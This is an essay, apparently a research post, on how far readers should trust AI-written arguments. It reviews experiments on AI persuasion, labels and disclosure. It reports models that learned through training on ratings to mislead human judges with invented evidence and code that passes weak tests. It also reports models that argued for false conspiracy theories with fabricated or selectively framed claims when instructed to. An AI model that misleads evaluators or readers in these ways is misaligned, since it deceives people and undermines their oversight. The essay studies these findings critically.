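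Approving a text has one advantage over composing it, because people often notice gaps in someone else's argument that they would overlook in their own. Schwitzgebel's reasons make it plausible that approval is the weaker filter overall, but he doesn't measure the difference.

His claim is limited to how much attention and trust a text deserves from readers who can't evaluate all of it. A sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and he says he isn't calling for a blanket rejection of LLMs in philosophical writing.

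In comments on Daily Nous, Dale Miller agreed that human authorship helps in deciding whether to read an unknown paper found online, but thought the author matters much less once the journal *Ethics* has published a paper. Another commenter replied that papers in top journals vary a lot, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any reviewer. If Miller is right, Schwitzgebel's argument applies better to research posts than to the journals he was writing about, because most posts have no reviewers. A third commenter, Eli Alshanetsky, accepted that an expert's choice of words is valuable but pointed out that journals can't verify who chose them. A rule requiring human authorship would depend on authors' honesty and editors' guesses, and it would favour people editors already trust.

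### Whether to discount an argument after reading it

Most people in these debates accept that readers may skip AI text to save time. Patrick Lin, a Daily Nous commenter, defends this because a person with a model can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. People disagree more about whether a reader who has found an essay convincing should trust it less because an AI wrote it. One forum user called doing so prejudice.

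The opposing case contrasts a paper set in Comic Sans with one whose author has a history of faking data. A reader might expect the Comic Sans paper to be bad, because serious authors rarely use that font, but after a careful reading the font should make no difference. With the other paper, the reader should stay suspicious even after a careful reading, because faked data can look good. AI authorship is like the font if careful readers catch whatever is wrong with AI arguments, and like the history of fraud if they don't.

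The invented figures used earlier show how large the discount could be. In that example, AI authors were no more accurate than people but made more convincing errors, so a convincing argument was sound 63% of the time if a person wrote it and 36% if a model did. Suppose the reader then checks further and rejects nine in ten of the unsound arguments that had convinced them, but none of the sound ones. Of the arguments that remain, 94% of those by people and 85% of those by models are sound. Who wrote the argument now matters much less, but it would still matter unless the checking caught every unsound argument. A large enough gain in AI authors' accuracy would also cancel the discount.

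A second reason for a discount is what an essay leaves out. If a biologist who studies bees doesn't mention that a chess program also weighs costs against rewards, a reader may suppose that she considered the comparison and had an answer too long to include. When a model wrote the essay and a person approved it, possibly nobody considered the comparison. Similarly, one Daily Nous commenter used to assume that a hard passage by a human philosopher would make sense if they worked at it, but had no such confidence in one that Claude had written. They hadn't realised before how much they relied on that trust.

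People who write with AI complain that readers use this suspicion as an excuse to dismiss posts. One forum user with a full-time job had used a model to help develop and draft a post they wouldn't otherwise have had time to write. By their account, the most popular comments were about whether AI had written it, and readers demanded the rigour of an academic paper from a post meant to start a discussion. The user feared that people with little time or poor English would decide not to post at all. They also compared readers to a court, which mustn't lower the standard of proof because of statistics about people like the defendant. Others replied that courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is terrible, while wrongly dismissing a decent post does little harm.

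The complaint is right that trusting a text less because AI wrote it doesn't answer its argument. Knowing how often convincing AI essays are wrong doesn't help anyone find the step that fails, and commenting only "this is AI" gives the author nothing to correct. A flaw the reader has found should count the same whoever wrote the text, but the number of other flaws the reader expects to have missed can reasonably depend on who wrote it.

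### The case for judging the work alone

Some philosophers think authorship should matter very little. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy, so if an AI can write an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep and submits it to a journal with an honest cover letter. They expect most people would say the journal should publish it.

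Eva and colleagues propose that every AI paper have a human sponsor. Two logicians might ask a model to survey a neglected problem, check the result and its citations as they would check their own work, and submit it openly as an AI paper they vouch for. Journals could limit the number of sponsored papers, for example by allowing each philosopher one a year or by requiring three sponsors for each paper. If a paper was bad, the sponsor would take most of the blame and the editors some of it. Eva and colleagues don't think accountability is strictly necessary, since journals also publish work by pseudonymous and dead authors.

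Bob's paper is excellent by assumption, but in practice someone has to find out whether a paper is excellent. Eva and colleagues define an excellent paper as one that is original, well-written, timely, compelling and insightful, and a persuasive paper can seem to be all of these even when its conclusion doesn't follow. They discuss a related objection from a reviewer, who said that journals can assume human authors aren't slipping in falsehoods but can't assume this about AI. They answer that reviewers ought to check arguments anyway, that competition gives AI companies a reason to make models more accurate, and that the sponsor will already have vetted the paper.

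They also argue that an unreliable author matters less in philosophy than in news, because a philosophy paper is supposed to contain its own proof and readers usually have enough information to judge it. The bee paragraph does give readers everything they need to spot the equivocation, but they may still miss it. The proposal is strongest for journals, where specialists look for such problems before publication, whereas on a forum the sponsor's check might be the only one.

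Daniel Kodsi, who edits The Philosophers' Magazine, says of academic writing more generally, "What matters is the research, not the researcher." He regards AI as one more support for writers, like editors and dictionaries. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, a reply on a blog by a teacher of academic writing, says that publishing spreads results and also exposes researchers to correction by colleagues who know their methods. If the method is at fault, somebody has to change how they work, and a person who wrote their own argument knows how its parts connect and which ones to revise.

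For some research Kodsi is plainly right. In the summer of 2026, Daily Nous commenters argued about whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be worth reading. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the help of AI. Mathematicians can check such a proof without knowing anything about its author, although Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, admired Alpöge's announcement for being so clearly human. Lin had argued in the summer that philosophy is different because it usually has no way to check an answer. Matthew Braham replied that some philosophical claims can be checked, such as the claim that Kant's formulations of his moral law are equivalent. The claim that bees suffer isn't one of these, so readers have more use for a researcher they can question about it.

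Kodsi's magazine, The Philosophers' Magazine, also published *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), an essay credited to ChatGPT 5.4. The essay argues that what a text does for its readers matters more than where it came from, and it argues quite well against the idea that writing gets its value from the writer's struggle. It grants that there are "real questions about disclosure, trust, and norms" but hardly discusses whom readers should trust. It also says that critics keep making certain claims but doesn't name any critics. A reader who suspects that the essay chose weak opponents can't ask the author which critics it meant, because OpenAI was due to retire the model two weeks after the essay appeared. The editor could explain why he published the essay, but he might not be able to say which critics it refers to.

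### Which defences need an author

Part of the disagreement arises because authorship serves several purposes. *What's the point of authors?* (Habgood-Coote, 2024) distinguishes five: giving credit, creating a speaker to whom the claims belong, helping readers judge credibility, holding someone accountable, and supporting a market in ideas. A human sponsor can serve some of these purposes for an AI text. Habgood-Coote's paper lists its writer, spokesperson and guarantor separately, though Habgood-Coote fills all three roles.

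The table sorts the eight reader defences in the same way, together with the benefit of the doubt that readers give to gaps.

| Defence | AI text, nobody vouches | AI text, a named person vouches for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| The author's record | Mostly fails | Survives, as that person's record of vetting |
| Quality of prose | Fails | Fails, since the model still chose the words |
| Visible effort | Fails | Fails, unless the person says what work they did |
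| Detail and citations | Fail as a sign of knowledge | Partly survive, since the person answers for errors |
| The chance to question the author | Fails | Survives as far as the person understands the argument |
| Benefit of the doubt over gaps | Fails | Survives only if the person thought about the gap |
| Checking claims | Never depended on an author | Same |
| The verdict of other readers | Never depended on an author | Same |
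| Declining to be moved | Never depended on an author | Same |

Readers of an AI-written post mostly can't judge it by the author's record, although models have reputations too. Eva and colleagues suggest that readers could judge a paper's credibility partly by which model wrote it. That would help with citations, where a model's error rate is measurable, but less with claims about animal minds, where even a human author's record isn't much use.

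Anyone can paste the bee paragraph into Claude and ask what "registers as bad" means, and the answer may well expose the problem. This checks the text but can't replace questioning its author, because a new conversation doesn't include the one that produced the draft. The model can suggest what the phrase might mean, but it can't report why it was chosen or what the poster left out.

A text can also lack a named author when no AI is involved. Sloan notes that the big AI companies rarely sign their publications, and asks, "Who wrote this?" Even if a person wrote every word of an unsigned publication, readers don't know whose record to look up or whom to ask.

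Vouching for a text works only if it covers the whole text. In 2025, the philosopher David Gunkel published a paper with a note saying that he and ChatGPT had written it together and that their contributions were hard to separate. Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT* accepts that way of working but objects to the note. Human co-authors can't always separate their contributions either, which is why each takes responsibility for the entire paper. ChatGPT can't take responsibility, so on this view the note leaves nobody responsible for an unspecified part of the paper.

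If Schwitzgebel is right that people readily agree with sentences that are already written, even an honest sponsor may miss mistakes a writer would have caught. A name at the top of a post shows who will take the blame, but not how closely that person read it. Readers would learn more if the sponsor wrote that they had read the three bee experiments themselves, weren't sure about the step from weighing to suffering, and hadn't checked the part about charities.

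## Experiments on how well AI persuades people of false claims

### Training on ratings

If training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing, people should accept more of a model's wrong answers after the training than before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings. One model read a passage a few thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

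Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions, using scores from software that predicts how people would rate an answer. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when they were right.

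The judges accepted 41% of the models' wrong answers about passages before training and 65% afterwards. With a second rating predictor, built from votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, that share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of faulty programs the judges accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The models' accuracy barely changed, and the judges worked about as hard as before.

Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which showed that something was wrong. After training, its arguments stuck to one answer, and their invented evidence looked relevant. The faulty programs also became harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, which those programs tended to pass.

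Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So the problem came from training on ratings, and training on correctness fixed much of it. This fix requires known answers, which nobody has for questions like whether bees suffer.

Three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length, so the judges must have relied on the model's argument and what they found by skimming. Someone who read the whole passage would presumably have caught more. But a person reading a long post with thirty links is in much the same position, since they won't open most of the links.

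### Training and prompting for persuasion

Those models are small and old by now. Later evidence about training comes from a much larger set of experiments on political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK chat with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, while the model argued for a position on some issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. These ratings don't measure how often people ended up with a false belief, because opinions about tax or transport are mostly not true or false. But Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 supporting claims, using an AI fact-checker whose scores closely tracked those of professionals. It rated 81% as accurate.

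To train for persuasion directly, researchers built a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor picked the one it rated most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training models to imitate 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly changed persuasiveness.

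Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained for its own purposes. The March 2025 version shifted opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the two, so we don't know whether approval training was the cause, though the pattern is what we would expect from Wen and colleagues' result.

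Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight instructions to the AI, including ones to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The most effective was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Participants therefore heard nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

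The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and having more of them be false made no visible difference. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence without being able to tell how good it was. This is a problem for readers who take detail and citations as a sign that an author knows the subject.

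### Claude against paid human persuaders

A quiz has right answers, so it can show whether persuasion leaves people believing something false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either one of 354 human persuaders or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software secretly and randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers picked the assigned answer.

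| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it argued for falsehoods. The table doesn't show that Claude was better at arguing for falsehoods than for truths, even though the drop looks larger than the gain, because people who get 70% right on their own can gain only 30 points but can lose 70.

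In the invented example earlier, 63% of convincing arguments by people were sound, compared with 36% of those by an equally accurate AI. These results allow the same calculation with real data. The human and AI partners were equally accurate by design, since each argued for the right answer about half the time. When a quiz taker's answer matched the one the partner argued for, it was right 71% of the time with a human partner and 66% with Claude. With no persuasion, it would have been right 70% of the time. The 5-point gap between human partners and Claude is in the same direction as the 27-point gap in the invented example, but far smaller.

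Claude's persuasive advantage over the human partners also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question, almost entirely on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. They went along with Claude 73% of the time before that happened and 61% of the time afterwards. The same experience with a human partner made no difference.

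The quiz takers judged their partner by its record, which they could do because they already knew some of the answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues similarly found that a record helps only people who learn how earlier claims turned out. A reader of posts on animal minds may never reach a claim they can check against something they know.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers, 35% to 28%, but did not reliably beat them at arguing for right ones. These comparisons are weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the human results from the first experiment.

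The human persuaders were a weak baseline. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Claude also used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did, which may also explain some of its lead.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the issues in advance, and offered a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people's political opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. But the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

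People writing research posts have no time or length limit. If AI is more persuasive in live chat because it writes faster and says more, a person who spends three weeks on a post could match it. A model would still need only an afternoon, so readers would see more posts full of evidence from people who hadn't spent weeks on them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the truth advantage. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. A model then argued for or against the theory in a chat that usually lasted five to ten minutes. An AI fact-checker later rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for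 one almost always meant arguing for something false.

In the first study, 1,092 Americans talked to a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people and got similar results, with belief rising by 11.9 points or falling by 12.9. On average, GPT-4o was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it.

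Large changes of mind were a partial exception. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Perhaps a good rebuttal can persuade people that a theory is false, while a good argument for one mostly makes them think it might be true.

Participants in these two studies also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and as giving them more new information, although the combined ratings from all four studies favoured the model that argued against them. People understandably value new information in an argument, but a model can supply an unlimited amount of it by inventing evidence.

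#### An instruction to be accurate

In the third study, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but its arguments for one now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of false claims in its arguments for theories fell from 23% to 6%.

Part of the improvement came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the chats where it was supposed to. In those chats, it often began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, its effect was still almost two-thirds as large as when it was free to lie.

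It did this with claims that were nearly all true, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The bee paragraph has a different flaw, which is that it uses one word in two senses, but a reader who checked every factual claim in either case would find little to object to. This study is also the closest of the four to how people normally produce research posts. Few people tell a model to lie, but many ask it to argue for a conclusion and get the facts right.

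#### Four newer models

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues assigned 1,272 people to four newer models that had their ordinary safeguards and were again allowed to invent evidence. The table gives the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% of chats | 41% | +23 points |
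| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 points |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so developers can evidently build a capable model that won't follow such an instruction. Among the other three models, those that lied more were not more persuasive. The share of false claims was about half as large for Claude as for Gemini, yet Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much. This fits the earlier finding that made-up information didn't make the models more persuasive.

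These three models also lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when they argued against theories. Gemini was more persuasive when arguing for the truth and Claude when arguing for the falsehood, so the truth advantage seems to vary by model.

#### Corrections and sharing

After each chat in favour of a theory, Costello and colleagues told the participant that the AI might have used false information, and a second model rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study this cut belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction therefore reversed the new beliefs, but everyone received it within minutes, along with an admission that the first model had probably misled them. A correction under a research post usually comes days later, after most readers have left, and the author may well dispute it.

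The fourth study also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it from Claude, Grok or Gemini, it rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be chance. People whose beliefs had changed a lot were still reluctant to share them. If the same is true of forum readers, only some of the people convinced by a persuasive but wrong post will say so in the comments.

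### Persuasion nobody asked for

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade. Most people who use a model to research a post don't do that, so it matters how models argue without that instruction. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (April 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations started from 40 Reddit posts that asked for information or advice, and a model played the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, labeled which of 40 persuasive techniques appeared in the replies.

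All but 3 of 7,657 AI replies to Reddit posts used at least one persuasion technique, even though the AI was not instructed to persuade. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of replies. Among 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63% used some technique and 23% appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience than the AI did.

The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because giving a reason for advice counts as an appeal to logic, and most people would want a model to give reasons. Reddit comments are often only a line or two long, which leaves less room for techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or whether the replies were true. The useful finding is that models give reasons and evidence by default. In the political experiments, the instruction that worked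 best was to use facts and evidence. Results from instructed models may therefore be a fair guide to the style of argument models use without instructions, though probably not to how forcefully they argue.

Unobtrusive persuasion can be very weak. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used in daily life. With some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

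One reason is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the first group never saw it mentioned. Another is that mentions were short, typically 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even people who received a persuasive message changed their views much less than those in the open conversation. People also noticed something, since the group as a whole rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

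The first reason doesn't apply to research posts, because someone who opens a post about bees has chosen to read an argument about bees. In that respect a post is more like the open conversation. But researchers usually pay people to take part in such conversations, whereas a post has to attract readers. Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, so their result doesn't compare true claims with false ones.

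In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a November 2026 LessWrong post, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that models now beat the best human persuaders in studies but argues that there is no sign of this in the real world, even though every political campaign could use these models. Looking for visible effects is a reasonable test for mass persuasion, which ought to show up somewhere in politics, but a poor one for research posts, because outsiders wouldn't notice if a wrong argument about insect sentience convinced 300 readers and two grantmakers.

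### Lay readers and short texts

None of these studies used expert readers. The closest were the student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who could run the code they were judging but still accepted almost half of the faulty programs the model wrote after training. The debaters were experts at persuasion, but their audience was ordinary members of the public.

Slight evidence suggests that knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. But those figures only compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far knowledgeable participants moved in total. In the conspiracy studies, more educated people and frequent users of AI were slightly harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade.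 These results are little help in predicting how a biologist would respond to the bee paragraph. She might see at once that "registers as bad" has two meanings, or her familiarity with the experiments might make her less careful about the sentence that follows them.

None of the studies used research-length text either. The longest single arguments that participants could read outside a conversation were the 200-word political messages in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those messages moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41% to 52% more persuasive. The newer models in the conspiracy studies wrote about 2,600 words per chat, as much as a fairly long post, but spread over several replies to what the participant had just written.

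Unlike a post, a conversation lets a model answer a person's particular doubts, and the chatty manner may itself win trust. An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was wrong (reported for Penn State University by McVerry, 2026, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). On this evidence, a written post should persuade less than a chat of the same length.

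A long post can surround one bad step with pages of good material. A reader who has checked the first five claims and found them correct is likely to check the sixth less carefully. The 200-word messages were too short for this, as were the quiz questions, which each took only a few lines.

The strongest evidence that AI is more persuasive than people comes from live conversation, where it can type faster than they can. Comparisons between AI and human writing are less one-sided. Tadepalli summarises a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. The results varied widely, partly depending on whether the AI chatted or wrote a single message.

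## Experiments on what protects readers

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much people change their minds when a model argues with them. Fewer test specific defences, usually by changing one thing people know about the model or its argument and checking whether they still follow the model when it is wrong.

### Learning an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop following a model that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, but the instructions to participants didn't mention this. It built up a good or bad record on the first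 four questions, and on the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

The hardest test for the model was in the third experiment, where 203 students chatted with it. For the fifth question, the researchers picked the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

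| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the right answer after each chat | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the fifth question, and about 90% switched regardless of the model's record.

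Everyone who switched answers in the third experiment gave up a correct one. Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. A politician whose AI adviser has been right for months would be in the same position if the adviser then made a false claim.

Readers without feedback may do better in ordinary life than the students did in this experiment. Each student had confidently got two of the first four questions right and two wrong, so a model that was always right and a model that was always wrong each agreed with them twice. The students therefore couldn't use their own beliefs to tell which model they had. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people who saw Claude argue against something they were sure of did follow it less afterwards. A biologist reading posts about bees could probably learn something about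 an author's reliability in the same way, because most of what she is sure of in her own field is true.

Students also noticed that a model was unreliable without always acting on it. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the always-wrong model had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, students got feedback and rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on a question they were unsure about. They also thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to argue for false answers.

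### Human advisers and the truth advantage

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the right answers afterwards. Their final answer was GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before it had a track record, 83% followed GPT-5 and 50% followed a person. Mistakes reduced trust in GPT-5. On the last question, 90% followed it if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, those figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference.

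These human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts. They had to argue against their own answer about half the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Someone who has studied bees for ten years might gain much more from a good record, because they could explain why they were right.

Jones and colleagues also looked at whether models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. They pooled the questions where participants couldn't tell from the model's record whether it was right. Models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. Nearly all of this gap came from confident participants. Someone who was 50% sure of their answer was about as easy to move toward a false answer as toward a true one. When participants were 90% sure, the model did about 17 points better arguing for the right answer,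 mainly because people who were confident and right kept their answer.

However, people's confidence was a poor guide to when they should keep their answer. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers had picked tricky questions, but research posts often deal with such questions too.

In the third experiment, some students saw only a static hint, a single line naming one answer as correct. On the last question, 17% of them followed the hint, while 42% of students who chatted with the model followed it. Correct hints were no more persuasive than wrong ones. Among students without feedback, hints on the earlier questions persuaded 25% when they were right and 32% when they were wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion helps expose weak positions.

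An essay may still have a truth advantage even if a hint doesn't, because a hint gives no reasons and an essay may give thousands of words of them. But readers can't interrupt an essay, and interruptions seem to explain part of the truth advantage in the chats. Models gave up a false position in 8% of the chats where they had to defend one, and a true position in only 1 chat out of 1,467. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days. Models had to argue that it would reach half its final size on day 5, when the answer is day 9, and they gave in 54% of the time. If the same model had written an essay defending day 5, no reader could have made it back down. When Jones and colleagues left out the chats where the model gave in, the overall truth advantage became too small to distinguish clearly from chance, though it still grew with participants' confidence.

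### Labels

Many proposals for protecting readers start with labelling AI-written text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Their study used written messages, so it is more relevant to research posts than most persuasion studies. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

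The messages raised support by an average of almost 10 points out of 100. The difference between an AI label and no label was 0.1 points, and the experiment was large enough that a true difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of effect. Older people were the one exception, responding worse to the AI label than to the human one.

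*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) summarises some earlier experiments in which people rated arguments with an AI label as less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured people's views before and after reading. The results are compatible if readers rate an AI argument lower when asked about its quality but are still swayed by it.

It isn't clear that the label should have reduced persuasion in this case. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so ignoring the label did readers no harm. A useful label would make people more resistant to bad arguments without making them more resistant to good ones, and an experiment that uses only accurate messages can't test whether a label does this. The Debrief reported a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If this effect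 is common, labels would shrink the truth advantage.

Labelling only some texts also has side effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after the researchers explained how the labelling worked. On a forum where some authors disclose AI use and others hide it, readers might therefore place extra trust in those who hide it. Authors also have a reason to hide their AI use. In 13 experiments recounted in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people trust someone less after that person discloses AI use, whether or not disclosure is compulsory.

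### Saying what the model was told to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared labels, which disclose where a text came from, with information about what the text is for. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a model that argued for a policy. The model followed an instruction to use facts and evidence and not reveal that it was trying to persuade. This instruction had worked best in the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

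| What people saw | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | +12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | +13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the model's aim and instructions | +6.3 points |

The plain label added little, because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller notice disclosed which policy the model would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. People who saw this notice argued back more and found the chat more manipulative. They didn't end the conversation early, so the smaller effect wasn't due to hearing less of the argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the notice mattered. The instruction to hide the goal may have been especially off-putting, and most authors would have no such instruction to disclose.

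On a research post, the equivalent would be a line such as "I asked Claude for the strongest case that bees suffer". Readers would then know that the text isn't a balanced assessment of the evidence, which they can't learn from "written with AI". But the experiment didn't compare true claims with false ones, so the notice may have weakened good arguments as much as bad ones. Such a line also works only if authors are honest about what they asked for. Even if an author fully disclosed a neutral prompt, such as "write a post about whether bees suffer", the post might still be heavily one-sided.

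General warnings seem to do less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people without the banner did, but the banner had no detectable effect on how sure they were that they had been in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends.

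The fuller notice may have worked better because it named the conclusion people should watch for. Flattery may also be harder to discount than an argument about transport policy, since people want to believe they were right. Either explanation suggests that putting "this text may contain errors" at the top of a long post would achieve little, because the reader wouldn't know which claims to doubt.

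### Noticing that an argument doesn't follow

Readers may not need to know anything about the author if they can see that an argument is bad. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people, who rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and people could change their rating. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, already an old model when the paper came out.

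When the system called a false headline true, its verdict alone raised ratings by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised them by another 0.32. When it called a true headline false, the verdict alone lowered ratings by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered them by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because honest explanations often confirmed what people already thought.

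Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. Suppose a headline says that a town has banned bicycles. "True, because the council's ban took effect in May" is valid, even if the council never passed a ban. "True, because bicycles cause many accidents there" is invalid, because the town could have many bicycle accidents without banning bicycles.

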